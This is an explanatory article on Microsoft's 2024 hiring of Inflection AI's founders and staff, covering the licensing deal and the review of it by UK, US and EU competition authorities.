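# Mustafa Suleyman's move from Inflection AI to Microsoft in 2024

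## Inflection AI and the agreements of March 2024

On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, two of the three founders of the artificial-intelligence start-up Inflection AI, along with most of the company's roughly 70 employees. Suleyman became chief executive of Microsoft AI, a new division for consumer products, and Simonyan became its chief scientist. Instead of buying Inflection, Microsoft signed several agreements with it, most importantly a licence to use its technology, and reportedly paid about $650 million.

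The usual word for such a move is acqui-hire, which means hiring a company's team, with or without buying the company. Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million* likened the deal to an acqui-hire "but without an acquisition". Inflection continued as a separate business. Its statement of the same day, *The new Inflection* (2024), named Sean White as chief executive and said the company would now build custom models for commercial customers.

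Microsoft was vague at first about how many people it was hiring. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told employees that "several members of the Inflection team" had chosen to join, in a memo titled *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot*. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's merger regulator, later obtained internal papers from both companies and found that almost the whole team had moved. The CMA's full decision, *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), is the most detailed public account of how the deal worked. But the CMA redacted every payment amount and much of the companies' reasoning, so the reported figures come from journalists, whose sources are mostly unnamed.

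### Inflection before the deal

Suleyman had co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2010. Google bought it in 2014, and he left Google in 2022. Simonyan had sold his first company to DeepMind and then led its work on scaling up deep learning. Suleyman announced their new company in March 2022 on the website of Greylock, the venture capital firm that incubated it. The third founder was Reid Hoffman, a Greylock partner who had co-founded LinkedIn.

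Inflection's product was Pi, a free chatbot released in May 2023. The name stands for "personal intelligence", and the company meant Pi to be a supportive companion that gave advice in a conversational style. It was available on the web, on iPhones and through messaging services such as WhatsApp. Pi ran on a foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. Inflection built its own, and the last version before the deal was Inflection-2.5. Axios' *Inflection AI's friendly chatbot tops 1 million daily users* (2024) quotes Suleyman as saying it was "neck and neck with GPT-4 for quality", referring to OpenAI's leading model. Suleyman had an interest in praising Inflection's model, but Microsoft also told the CMA that it performed comparably to many competitors on standard tests and cost less to train and run than some of the leading ones.

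Inflection AI also raised $1.525 billion, by its own count, in two rounds. The first, in early 2022, brought in $225 million from Greylock, Microsoft, Hoffman, Bill Gates, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and others. Microsoft, Hoffman, Gates, Schmidt and the chip maker Nvidia led the second, which raised $1.3 billion in June 2023. That round valued the company at $4 billion, according to a source cited in *Microsoft notches a win in AI arms race by hiring DeepMind's co-founder* (Bass, 2024). Reuters' *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents* described the $1.3 billion as a mix of cash and cloud credit, which pays for rented computing. With Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave, Inflection was building a cluster of 22,000 H100s, Nvidia's processors for AI work, which it called the largest AI cluster in the world.

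Pi's audience was relatively small. In early March 2024 Inflection reported 1 million daily and 6 million monthly users, while OpenAI had reported 100 million weekly users the previous November. Suleyman told Axios that Pi's user base had been growing by about 10% a week for two months, which would have roughly doubled it. The CMA found that Pi's UK web visits barely grew between January and April, while those of many rivals rose materially. The two claims can both be true, since the CMA's data covered only the UK and excluded visits through apps, but the web figures make it hard to believe that Pi was growing quickly.

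Inflection also had almost no income. Suleyman told Bass that the company had not found an effective business model, and Microsoft told the CMA that subscriptions were unlikely to pay for developing new models, given how few users Pi had. Inflection needed new models most, because a chatbot built on an old one soon falls behind. Gary Rivlin, who put Inflection at the centre of a book about the AI industry, says in Next Big Idea Club's *Microsoft, Google, and Beyond* that by early 2024 the founders realised they had to raise another $2 billion for the next 12 months alone. That was more than Inflection had raised since it was founded, while Microsoft, Google and Meta could each draw on tens of billions in cash. Inflection talked to several investors about a new round in those months.

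### From letter of intent to announcement

Nadella and Suleyman had known each other for years. Bass reported that they began discussing a job for Suleyman at Microsoft several months before the announcement. Suleyman wanted to bring his staff along, according to the newsletter article *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection*. Nadella had tried something similar in November 2023, when Microsoft offered to hire Sam Altman and many of his colleagues after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive. That plan lapsed when Altman returned to his post.

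The CMA blacked out the dates of the negotiations, but the documents it cites carry dates of their own:

- 1 March: the letter of intent.
- 12 March: the papers that Microsoft's board considered.
- 13 March: a meeting of Inflection's board.
- 18 March: the signing of the agreement on transition services.
- 19 March: the public announcement.

The letter of intent was already six days old when Axios published Suleyman's account of Pi's growth on 7 March. According to the CMA, the letter included a commitment by both companies intended to keep the team together, but the regulator redacted the details. Nadella did not tell Altman, whose company OpenAI was Microsoft's closest partner in AI, until 18 March, the day before the news became public.

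### What each part of the deal did

Microsoft offered jobs to all of Inflection's employees. Those who accepted resigned and signed new contracts with Microsoft, so no employment contracts were transferred. No offer depended on how many colleagues accepted, and a few people stayed at Inflection or went elsewhere. Microsoft later cited these facts when it argued to the CMA that the deal was not a merger.

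The CMA found that the job offers and the other agreements all depended on Inflection and its shareholders first signing a waiver of any claim against Microsoft for soliciting and hiring the staff. Microsoft had an obvious reason to want this, because investors had put $1.5 billion into a company whose value lay largely in its people, and Microsoft, one of those investors, was about to hire nearly all the staff.

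Microsoft bought a non-exclusive licence to all of Inflection's intellectual property for developing foundation models and chatbots, as it stood at the date of the agreement. Inflection kept ownership and could still use the technology and license it to others. Early coverage understated the licence's scope. *Why Microsoft's surprise deal with $4 billion startup Inflection* (Robison, 2024) repeated a Forbes report that no intellectual property was changing hands, which was correct about ownership but misleading about Microsoft's right to use the technology.

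It is less clear why Microsoft wanted the licence. According to Fast Company's *Microsoft's Inflection AI grab likely cost more than $1 billion*, Microsoft was buying the right to sell access to Inflection's model through Azure, its cloud service, over several years. Microsoft told the CMA that the licence let its new employees use what they knew without the risk of a lawsuit. A Microsoft source had already said much the same to the news site The Information, adding that the protection held "even if it doesn't end up using the software". The technology writer M.G. Siegler, who quotes that report at length in *This is Expensive Coffee*, concluded that Microsoft would have skipped the licence if it had thought it could get away with hiring the team alone. That is his guess, but Microsoft's explanation to the CMA lends it some support.

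The remaining agreements kept Inflection running. Microsoft enlarged the line of credit it had earlier given the start-up and lifted restrictions on how Inflection could spend it. The Information put the renegotiated line at $140 million, partly to pay for Microsoft's own services. Under the transition services agreement, Microsoft assigned some of the people it had just hired to give Inflection engineering and technical help for a limited period. Inflection's new staff evidently needed know-how that had moved to Microsoft to keep the systems going.

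Microsoft also gained access to computing clusters. The CMA blacked out the terms and Microsoft's reason for wanting the capacity, and said it would have reached the same conclusion about the deal without them. Bloomberg reported that Inflection was trying to shed computing power and sought a partial refund from CoreWeave, its cloud provider. Siegler noticed that 22,000 chips at roughly $30,000 each come to $660 million, close to the reported price of the whole deal, and wondered whether that was a coincidence. It probably is, because the refund request suggests that Inflection was renting its chips and had none to sell.

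Pi stayed with Inflection. Microsoft told the CMA that none of the agreements transferred the service, its users or their data, and that it did not plan to move Pi's users to its own products.

### The reported price and the investors' payout

The Information first reported the figure of about $650 million, which comprised $620 million for the licence and about $30 million for the waiver. Fast Company put the waiver at $33 million and wrote that the companies confirmed the $620 million, although both also declined to comment on the record. The licence fee is therefore the best-supported figure available.

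These figures leave out pay. A source with direct knowledge of the deal told Fast Company that the total was likely above $1 billion including what Microsoft would pay Suleyman, Simonyan and the others. If so, pay came to roughly $350 million or more, an average of about $5 million for each of 70 people. Suleyman's share was surely far above the average, though his Microsoft stock vests over ten years. According to a Microsoft source, the company based his package partly on the equity he held in Inflection. If so, Suleyman received as salary, bonus and stock some of what a buyer would ordinarily pay a founder for his shares. Microsoft's board papers used another total, which counted the line of credit as part of the consideration. The deal has no single price, and $650 million is best read as what Microsoft paid Inflection itself.

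Much of that money was for Inflection's investors. The company told them that they would get back all they had put in and more, The Information reported. First-round investors were to receive 1.5 times their investment and second-round investors 1.1 times. Taken at face value, the promise costs:

- first round: 1.5 × $225 million = $337.5 million
- second round: 1.1 × $1,300 million = $1,430 million
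- together: about $1.77 billion

Microsoft's $650 million covers little more than a third of this and leaves a gap of about $1.12 billion. The reported explanation is that Inflection had probably not spent much of the $1.3 billion it had raised nine months earlier, and could return that cash to investors. This is consistent with a Reuters report that the licence fee was going to Greylock, the investment firm Dragoneer and some others at 1.5 times their money, since both of those firms had invested in the first round. It is also consistent with an internal document seen by Fast Company, which put the expected cost of buying back shares at $380 million, near the first-round figure and far below the total. It looks as if Microsoft's fee paid the early investors and Inflection's own cash covered most of the payments to the later ones.

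Even so, $1.77 billion is an upper estimate. It assumes that the whole $1.3 billion arrived as cash, but Reuters reported that some of it was cloud credit, and Inflection would have had little reason to repay unused credit in dollars. It also assumes that every investor took the payout, including Microsoft, which had invested in both rounds and would partly have been paying itself. If neither correction applied, Inflection would have needed to still hold nearly three-quarters of all the money it ever raised, which is a lot for a company building a 22,000-chip cluster. We can't tell how far the corrections reduce the figure without Inflection's accounts.

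The agreements gave Inflection's investors a soft landing. Those who invested at the $4 billion valuation made 10%, though many of them must have hoped the company would become another OpenAI.

### Why Microsoft did not buy the company

Microsoft told the CMA that buying Inflection outright was not an option because it would have brought no material synergies. Microsoft already had its own AI assistant, Copilot (formerly Bing Chat), and did not want a second chatbot, Pi's user base or another trademark. The CMA accepted that Microsoft's internal documents supported this "to an extent", but said some also pointed to other motives, which it redacted.

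The explanation that Microsoft wanted only Inflection's staff, and took the licence only to avoid legal trouble over hiring them, is believable, since Pi was a small product with no revenue and Microsoft left it behind. But it does not explain why Microsoft paid $620 million for the licence. The sum makes more sense as the amount needed to get Inflection's shareholders to sign the waiver than as a price for software. Some observers suspected that Microsoft also avoided buying Inflection because a purchase would have invited a challenge from US competition authorities.

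### Reid Hoffman's two roles

Hoffman was on both sides of the deal. He had been a director of Microsoft since 2017, the year after it bought LinkedIn, and was a co-founder and director of Inflection. He had invested in both of Inflection's funding rounds, and Greylock, where he was a partner, had invested in the first. Microsoft's payment went to repay Inflection's investors, including Hoffman.

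The objection had been raised three months before the deal, when Meyer (2023) reported in *AI is exposing awkward ties on Meta and Microsoft boards* that Hoffman sat on Microsoft's board while Inflection's Pi competed with Copilot. "You cannot compete with the company on whose board you sit," Charles Elson, a specialist in corporate governance at the University of Delaware, told him. Meyer himself thought the overlap was legal, since he read the US ban on shared directors as applying only when both companies are listed. Directors ordinarily handle such a conflict by recusal, which means disclosing it, leaving the room and not voting. Nell Minow, another governance expert, doubted that this could work at Microsoft, because AI now affects every part of the company's strategy. A third expert, Douglas Chia, warned that if a corporation ends up buying the smaller rival, shareholders may sue on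 the ground that directors looked after their own interests.

GeekWire reports that Hoffman resigned from OpenAI's board in March 2023, citing possible conflicts with his AI investments and his role at Inflection. But he kept his seat on Microsoft's board.

Microsoft and Hoffman gave Meyer no comment. After the deal, Robison wrote that Hoffman would no doubt have had to recuse himself from an acquisition, and that the structure Microsoft chose left it unclear how the deal had come about. After her article appeared, Hoffman replied on LinkedIn that all of Inflection's investors would "have a good outcome today" and that he expected "good future upside". His reply does not establish whether he took part when Microsoft's board considered the deal, which is the most important fact for judging the conflict. He stayed on both boards afterwards. In June 2026 Microsoft disclosed that he would not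 stand for re-election at that year's annual meeting and said the decision was not due to any disagreement with the company, according to Reuters' *LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman to step down from Microsoft's board* (2026).

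## The UK merger review

Although Microsoft did not buy Inflection, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) still reviewed the deal. The CMA sent Microsoft a request for information dated 22 March 2024, three days after the announcement. In September it concluded that the hiring of Inflection's team was a merger under UK law, but that it posed no realistic threat to competition.

The CMA can review a deal as a merger only if it is what the law calls a relevant merger situation, and can act against it only if it also finds a substantial lessening of competition. So it had to decide whether hiring people can count as a merger, whether this deal was large enough to fall within its powers, and whether it harmed competition.

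### The timetable

The CMA's mergers intelligence unit, which looks for deals worth investigating, identified this one. The CMA invited public comments between 24 April and 9 May (*Microsoft / Inflection inquiry*, 2024) and opened its formal inquiry on 16 July. It obtained the companies' internal papers, sent questionnaires to competitors, and spoke to some of Inflection's investors and potential customers. Suleyman, by then a Microsoft executive, briefed officials on Inflection's old business in what the CMA called a "teach-in".

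The CMA normally has four months from the completion of a merger to send it for an in-depth investigation. That period would have run out around 19 July, three days after the formal inquiry opened, but two extensions moved the deadline to 20 September. The parties agreed to one extension of 20 working days. The other ran from 9 May to 12 June and followed their failure to comply with legal notices requiring information. The CMA said they had failed "with or without reasonable excuse", a stock phrase that doesn't show whether they were obstructive or just slow.

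The CMA gave its decision on 4 September and published the full text on 24 October. This was a phase 1 investigation, the short first stage of a UK merger review. Under *Mergers* (2025), the CMA's guidance on jurisdiction and procedure, the CMA needs only a realistic prospect of harm to send a case to phase 2, where it must find harm more likely than not. Microsoft therefore won at the stage where the CMA needs the least evidence to continue a case.

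### Can hiring people be a merger?

Under the Enterprise Act 2002, a merger happens when two enterprises come under common ownership or control. The Act defines an enterprise as "the activities, or part of the activities, of a business". It does not have to be a company, so Inflection's survival as a company did not rule out a merger.

An enterprise can be hard to tell from what lawyers call bare assets. The UK Supreme Court set out the distinction in 2015, in a case about the assets of SeaFrance, a ferry company that had stopped trading. The court did not want merger control to cover a company that grows by buying equipment and hiring workers on the open market. A buyer acquires an enterprise when it gets more than it could have got by buying the same things separately, and the extra comes from their earlier combination in a business. For example, ten cooks from ten restaurants are bare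 assets, but the whole kitchen of one restaurant, with its recipes and routines, might be an enterprise. The CMA also looks for economic continuity, meaning that some activity of the old business carries on under its new owner.

Microsoft told the CMA that it had only recruited individuals, without knowing how many would come, and that poaching staff was part of "a free and competitive labour market". The CMA replied that it looks at economic reality, and that the core of the team had moved, regardless of whether their employment contracts had transferred or been replaced by new ones. Even if the offers did not depend on one another, they all depended on the waiver. This is the CMA's best argument, because recruiters do not ordinarily pay an employer and its investors not to sue before hiring its staff.

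Microsoft also argued that Inflection had kept Pi and all its technology and could sell or license them as it liked, so Inflection still controlled the "commercial destiny" of the business. The CMA thought this gave too much weight to the technology. Foundation models and chatbots go out of date quickly, so rights in them are unlikely to hold their value unless a capable team keeps developing the product. The people who do that work are the core of such a business, and almost all of them had gone to Microsoft. Microsoft repeated the argument on 30 August, five days before the decision, citing Inflection's announcement that it would limit free use of Pi. Inflection did make that choice itself, but limiting use of its main product to reduce the load on its processors is weak evidence that the business had come through the deal intact.

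Microsoft also argued that Inflection's business had not continued because Microsoft had not taken over its business model. It described Inflection as an "AI studio" with two inseparable parts, in which Pi showed what the technology could do and sales to companies would pay for it. The facts were against this argument. Most of Inflection's staff had worked on Pi, the business side was at a preliminary stage, and the CMA found very few internal documents about it from before the deal. In any case, the Act also covers part of a business.

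The former Inflection employees now worked only on Microsoft's own projects, mainly Copilot, and Microsoft offered this as further proof that Inflection's activities had ended. The CMA concluded the opposite, because the team had built a consumer assistant at Inflection and was building one at Microsoft, with its existing plans, shared knowledge and habits of working together. The CMA reasoned that Microsoft could not have acquired this combination by recruiting people one at a time. As evidence of this continuity, it cited Microsoft's board papers, Suleyman's talk to Inflection staff on 19 March and planning documents from the following weeks, but it redacted nearly everything it took from them. Readers can therefore follow the CMA's reasoning but cannot judge how strong the evidence was, even though the case for calling the deal a merger depends on it.

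The CMA held that the team and its know-how "would be sufficient in itself" to make an enterprise, and that the licence only reinforced that conclusion. Elsewhere in the same decision, it wrote more cautiously that a team "may" be enough. The CMA did not need to decide whether a team alone was enough, because Microsoft had also taken a licence.

### Was the deal large enough?

A merger must also pass a size test. The turnover test sets a minimum for the acquired business's UK sales, now £100 million. Inflection, which offered Pi for free, did not meet that test, so the merger had to meet the share of supply test instead. A merger meets this test if the two businesses together supply at least 25% of some kind of goods or services in the UK and the merger adds to that share. The CMA has wide discretion to choose the kind of goods or services and the unit of measurement, and its choice does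 not have to match an economic market.

It chose visits from the UK to chatbot websites in February 2024, the last full month before the deal. The figures covered 14 chatbots and came through Microsoft from SimilarWeb, a company that analyses website traffic. The CMA published them only as ranges:

| Chatbot | Share of UK web visits, February 2024 |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 60–70% |
| Gemini (formerly Bard) | 10–20% |
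| Character.ai | 5–10% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 0–5% |
| Pi | 0–5% |
| ChatGPT, Copilot and Pi together | 60–70% |
| Copilot and Pi together | at most 10% |

The last row follows from the ranges above it. On this measure, Copilot and Pi would have fallen far short of 25%, so the CMA had jurisdiction only because it counted OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, as Microsoft's. The CMA reasoned that Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI, in 2019, had given Microsoft the ability to "materially influence" OpenAI's policy. Material influence is the lowest of three levels of control in UK merger law.

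The premise that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI looked uncertain in September 2024. The CMA was still investigating the partnership between the two companies, and wrote in the Inflection decision that it had not reached a view on whether it had jurisdiction over it. *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), which closed that investigation in March 2025, confirmed that Microsoft had acquired material influence in 2019 and added that Microsoft had acknowledged this.

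The CMA found that Microsoft's influence over OpenAI had not grown into de facto control, so there was no new merger to review, and it was years too late to review the influence Microsoft had gained in 2019. It stressed that this did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns. The CMA therefore could not conduct a merger review of Microsoft's influence over the maker of Britain's most popular chatbot, although that influence gave it jurisdiction over Microsoft's deal with Inflection, whose chatbot was one of the least popular.

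Microsoft also objected that its share had not grown, because the people it hired owned no chatbot and Pi's users had stayed with Inflection. The CMA answered that Pi's visits just before the deal were the best available measure of the strength of what Microsoft had acquired. That follows if the team was the business. But this is the weakest part of the CMA's case for jurisdiction, because Microsoft gained none of those visits and its share increased only in the CMA's calculation.

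Microsoft's complaints about the data matter less here because the combined share was so high. The figures left out use through apps or inside other software, and Microsoft had chosen the 14 chatbots on what it called an "ad-hoc best-efforts basis". But a longer list would hardly have helped. For a 60% share of the listed visits to fall to 25% of all visits, the true total would have to be 2.4 times as large, so the missing chatbots would have needed 1.4 times as many visits as all 14 on the list. App use could have shifted the shares too, but Microsoft itself described ChatGPT as the market leader.

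### Did the deal harm competition?

The CMA looked for horizontal unilateral effects, which arise when a company absorbs a rival, no longer risks losing customers to it, and so can raise prices or let quality and innovation slip. It examined two worldwide markets, consumer chatbots and foundation models. It used competition as it stood before the deal as its baseline, since nobody had proposed another. If anything, this overstated Inflection's strength as a competitor, because the company would have had to raise a great deal of money to carry on.

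Pi was the tenth largest of the 14 chatbots by UK visits, substantially smaller than the ninth, and was not gaining share. These numbers are less useful for judging competition than for deciding whether a 25% threshold is met. They cover one country in a worldwide market and run to April 2024, after most of the team had left. The CMA accepted that market shares have "material limitations" in such a young industry. It also collected numbers of monthly active users, but lacked data from some important companies and could say only that the two measures were consistent.

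Microsoft's internal documents are better evidence, because companies track the rivals that worry them. Microsoft regularly compared itself with other companies, but few of the documents mentioned Inflection, and the CMA found no sign that Microsoft was responding to Inflection's plans. The CMA also read documents from another company, whose name it redacted. A few of these, from late 2022 to mid-2023, described Inflection as a possible competitor in artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. Later documents tended to stress the differences between that company and Inflection.

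Some competitors called Inflection one of many companies in the field, and others did not know it well enough to comment. Two praised its engineers and managers, and one of them also valued its independence from the large technology groups.

Pi's main selling point was emotional intelligence, which the industry calls EQ. One competitor thought EQ was very important for chatbots and some expected it to matter more in future, but several were not concentrating on it. A number of competitors said that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and others already had good EQ. The CMA concluded that rivals could readily copy Pi's features if consumers came to value them. That is plausible, but it is more a judgement about the industry than a finding about Pi, because there was no objective way to measure EQ and almost none of the competitors gave a view on how good Pi's was.

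The CMA considered whether Inflection could have become a serious rival later. It did not need proof that Inflection's future products would succeed, because under its guidelines the loss of a company's efforts to innovate can be harmful in itself. But outside companies offered no evidence on whether Pi could have improved, and the CMA redacted most of what it had learned about Inflection's difficulties. It decided that Inflection had no strong capacity for innovation compared with its competitors and was unlikely to become a close rival to Microsoft.

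The CMA could treat the team's expertise as the heart of the business when deciding jurisdiction and still find that Inflection competed weakly, because a talented team can amount to a business even if it has few users and little income. But it considered only what customers lost when Inflection's team left the market, not what Microsoft gained. Neither of its theories covered, for example, whether the team would make Copilot harder to compete with, or whether large companies that hire whole teams leave too few experts for everyone else.

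The inquiry into foundation models was shorter, because Inflection had hardly begun to sell to businesses. Its website offered a waiting list for access to its model, and it had held talks with potential customers. One told the CMA that it had considered testing the model but that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could offer comparable qualities, including personality. Another could not name anything that made Inflection stand out. The CMA again saw no sign in Microsoft's files that the company had reacted to Inflection. It found no realistic prospect of a substantial lessening of competition in either market and closed the case.

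### What it means for later team hires

Because the CMA cleared the deal, Microsoft had little reason to challenge the finding on jurisdiction in court. Other companies therefore have only the CMA's reading of the law to go by. The CMA reached that reading at phase 1, when it had to believe only that there was or might be a merger.

The law firm Weil called the decision "a significant expansion" in how the CMA applies its powers. Under the CMA's guidance, a group of employees and their know-how could already count as an enterprise, but according to Weil the regulator had not considered an acqui-hire of this kind before. From December 2023 onwards, the CMA opened five investigations into AI partnerships, including those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic, and found jurisdiction only over Inflection. Weil expects the CMA to keep treating acqui-hires as possible mergers, though not every transfer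 of staff will qualify. Pizzetti and Marciniak (2025), in *You're acqui-hired!*, also expect such deals to attract antitrust scrutiny as they become more common. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026*, a guide for lawyers, treats it as settled that the UK regime can apply to the hiring of a team.

The CMA has since added the case to its guidance. A footnote in the December 2025 edition cites Inflection as the example of employees and know-how that make up an enterprise. In its decision, the CMA had found that the team and its know-how were enough to do so without the licence, but the footnote lists "the accompanying licensing arrangements" among the things that were sufficient, and cites the paragraph of the decision that says otherwise. This may be loose drafting or an unannounced change of position. The difference matters a good deal to a company that wants to hire a rival's whole team without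 taking a licence.

A few respondents to a consultation in mid-2025 asked the CMA to clarify other parts of the jurisdiction rules, including the concept of an enterprise. The CMA (2025) replied that this was outside the scope of its review. It also refused to set a minimum increase in share for mergers, so an addition as small as Pi's would still count.

The size test has since become easier to meet for a deal like this one. Under a newer "hybrid test", the CMA can review a merger if one business has UK turnover above £350 million and supplies at least 33% of some kind of goods or services in the UK, and the other has a connection to the UK. The merger does not have to increase anyone's share. Microsoft could probably meet the 33% threshold with one of its established products, and Pi's British users might well count as the UK connection. The CMA would then not have to rely on ChatGPT's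 visits or on an increase in share that existed only on paper.

Government reforms may narrow the CMA's powers again. Weil reported in 2025 that ministers would consult on uncertainty in the share of supply and material influence tests, both of which the CMA had needed to establish jurisdiction over the Inflection deal. According to Solicitors Journal's *Merger reform signals procedural shift, not enforcement retreat*, a consultation on merger reform ran until 31 March 2026, and the law was unlikely to change before the end of that year. The government confirmed its reforms in May 2026, and The Global Legal Post expects legislation to follow. If Parliament tightens either test, the CMA may have to rely on the hybrid test to review a similar deal.

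## The US inquiry and the other authorities

Companies do not have to report mergers in the UK, so the CMA considered only whether the deal was a merger and whether it harmed competition. US law requires companies to report large acquisitions before completing them, and Microsoft did not report this deal. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law, opened an inquiry into whether Microsoft had arranged the deal to avoid reporting it, and has not announced a result. The European Commission and Germany's competition authority both considered the deal a merger, but neither had the power to review it.

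### What companies must report in the United States

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 (HSR), the parties to an acquisition above a certain value must notify the FTC and the Department of Justice, and then usually wait 30 days before closing. The threshold in 2024 was $119.5 million, and for deals of up to $478 million the duty also depended on the size of the companies. Microsoft's reported licence fee of $620 million was over both limits, so the dispute is about whether Microsoft acquired anything that the Act covers.

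The HSR Act covers acquisitions of shares and assets. Microsoft bought no shares, and hiring staff does not ordinarily count as acquiring an asset, because an employer does not own its staff. FTC staff have long treated an exclusive licence, which shuts out even the owner, as a possible asset purchase. A non-exclusive licence generally need not be reported, because the owner can go on using the technology and licensing it to others. The only licences the HSR rules expressly address are those for pharmaceutical patents, where the test is whether "all commercially significant rights" change hands. Taken separately, neither Microsoft's job offers nor its licence looks reportable.

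But another HSR rule covers companies that split up or disguise an acquisition to avoid filing. The agencies disregard any transaction or "other device" used for that purpose and apply the Act to the substance of the deal. To use this rule against Microsoft, the FTC would have to show both that Microsoft meant to avoid a filing and that the deal was in substance a reportable acquisition.

If the FTC argues that Microsoft structured the deal to avoid merger review, Microsoft can reply, as it told the CMA, that it had no commercial reason to buy Inflection. Microsoft's internal documents would be the best evidence of whether that is true. To show that the deal was in substance an acquisition, the FTC could use the CMA's argument that a team, its know-how and a licence together make up a business. But an American court might not accept that argument, because the UK statute refers to the "activities"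 of a business and the US one refers to assets.

The maximum penalty in 2024 was $51,744 for each day of violation. If a violation began with the announcement on 19 March 2024 and were still continuing on 5 December 2026, the maximum for those 991 days would be about $51 million at the 2024 rate, a modest 8% of what Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection. Penalties can be much larger when a case covers many filings. *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260 as fiscal 2027 moves ahead* (Robinson, 2026) notes a proposed $250 million penalty against the private equity firm KKR.

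A deal that escapes the filing duty can still be illegal. Torys' *US antitrust regulators concerned with "acqui-hiring" in the tech sector* (2026) explains that the Clayton Act prohibits acquiring any part of a company's shares or assets if the effect may be to lessen competition substantially. This applies whether or not the parties had to file. The FTC can also seek a penalty for a missing filing even if a deal did no harm, so the CMA's finding that this one was harmless would not protect Microsoft from a filing case.

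### The FTC's inquiry into the deal

The Wall Street Journal revealed the inquiry in June 2024. It reported that the FTC wanted to know whether Microsoft had structured the deal to avoid a government review, and how and why the two companies had negotiated it. The agency had subpoenaed both companies for documents going back about two years, almost to Inflection's founding. Microsoft replied that the agreements had let it recruit a team to speed up work on Copilot while Inflection continued its independent business, and that it was confident it had met its reporting obligations.

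Two other FTC projects are easy to confuse with this inquiry. In January 2024, before the deal, the agency began a study of partnerships between large cloud companies and AI developers, such as Microsoft's with OpenAI. The FTC (2025) published the staff report in January 2025. The other project is a broad investigation of Microsoft's cloud, software licensing and AI businesses, which became public in November 2024. Progress in either project is not evidence of whether Microsoft should have reported the Inflection deal.

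No finding, charge or closure in the Inflection inquiry had become public by early December 2026. The last firm information is the Journal's report of June 2024. The lack of news doesn't show whether the inquiry is still open, because the FTC often drops investigations without announcing it. The government generally has five years to sue for a civil penalty, so a case remains possible into 2029. WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026) advised companies to prepare for questions even about acqui-hires they had already completed.

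The FTC now looks unlikely to bring a charge against Microsoft. The agency has changed leadership since it sent the subpoenas, and its new leaders have spent much of 2026 asking whether the rules cover this kind of deal. If the FTC did bring a case, Microsoft's lawyers would surely quote those questions in court.

### What FTC leaders have said since

Andrew Ferguson became FTC chairman in January 2025. A year later, he said the agency was "beginning to examine" acqui-hires to make sure companies were not using them to avoid merger review, according to Bloomberg's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026). The day before, commissioner Mark Meador had warned companies against "creative deal structures" and said the FTC could examine a talent deal even without a merger filing, according to Bloomberg's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws*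 (2026).

FTC staff went further in March, when a senior official argued that "reverse acqui-hires", deals that take a company's team but leave the company in existence, clearly amount to acquisitions of assets under US antitrust law (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Official Says 'Reverse Acquihires' Come With 'Risk'*). An FTC official also warned that failing to file could violate both the HSR Act and the Clayton Act (Kowarski, 2026, *Reverse acqui-hires may require US notification, FTC official warns*). A week later, the agency's top antitrust official said that such deals appeared designed solely to avoid reporting (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*).

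On 25 March, between those two sets of remarks, the agencies published a much less certain position. In their *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026), the FTC and DOJ asked whether the current HSR rules "adequately capture" licensing agreements and acqui-hires, and said they were considering rule changes to deal with them, including with some non-exclusive licences. The two positions are not quite contradictory, since a deal can be an asset acquisition under the Clayton Act without being covered by the filing rules. But the agencies would have had less reason to ask if they had been sure their rules already required a filing.

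A court could also strike down new rules, as a federal court in Texas did in February 2026 with the agencies' last revision of the HSR form. The agencies had to go back to accepting the old form while they appealed.

Comments on the request closed on 26 May. In June Ferguson told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that the FTC was still studying whether its tools were sufficient. He said the agency had become better at finding acqui-hires before they closed, which matters because a completed deal is hard to unwind. But he said the companies believed "they don't have to file with us at all". He also argued that the Trump administration reviewed mergers quickly enough for companies to stop "trying to come up with clever ways to get around the antitrust laws". This appeal for cooperation suggests that he did not yet have a rule he was confident of enforcing.

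### The European Commission and the Illumina judgment

The European Commission normally reviews mergers between companies with large turnovers, and Inflection had almost no turnover. But Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation lets national authorities refer smaller deals to the Commission, and seven member states asked it to examine this one.

The Commission had been encouraging such referrals even from countries that could not have reviewed a deal under their own law. It had used this approach to examine, and then block, the gene-sequencing company Illumina's purchase of Grail, a developer of cancer tests. On 3 September 2024 the EU Court of Justice ruled the approach unlawful. A national authority cannot refer a merger that falls below its own country's thresholds, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Top EU Court Annuls European Commission Block of Illumina/Grail Acquisition* (2024).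 The court found that one of Article 22's original aims was to help member states that had no merger control of their own.

All seven states then withdrew their requests. The Dutch authority, ACM, explained that the deal did not meet the Dutch thresholds and that it did not yet have the power to examine deals below them. The European Commission (2024) announced the withdrawals on 18 September, one day before its deadline for deciding on the requests, and attributed them to the judgment. The Commission took no decision because no valid request was left.

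The Illumina judgment therefore determined what the Commission did. According to MLex's *Microsoft-Inflection deal to escape EU review despite national requests* (2024), the Commission considered the deal a merger under EU law, rather than just recruitment, because assets went to Microsoft and Inflection changed its strategy. Without the judgment, the Commission might well have opened a review, although the CMA's findings about Pi suggest that it would have struggled to find any harm.

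Torys reports that the Commission is encouraging member states to refer acqui-hires that fall outside the usual thresholds. Since the Illumina ruling, only countries whose own law lets them examine a deal can refer it.

### Germany

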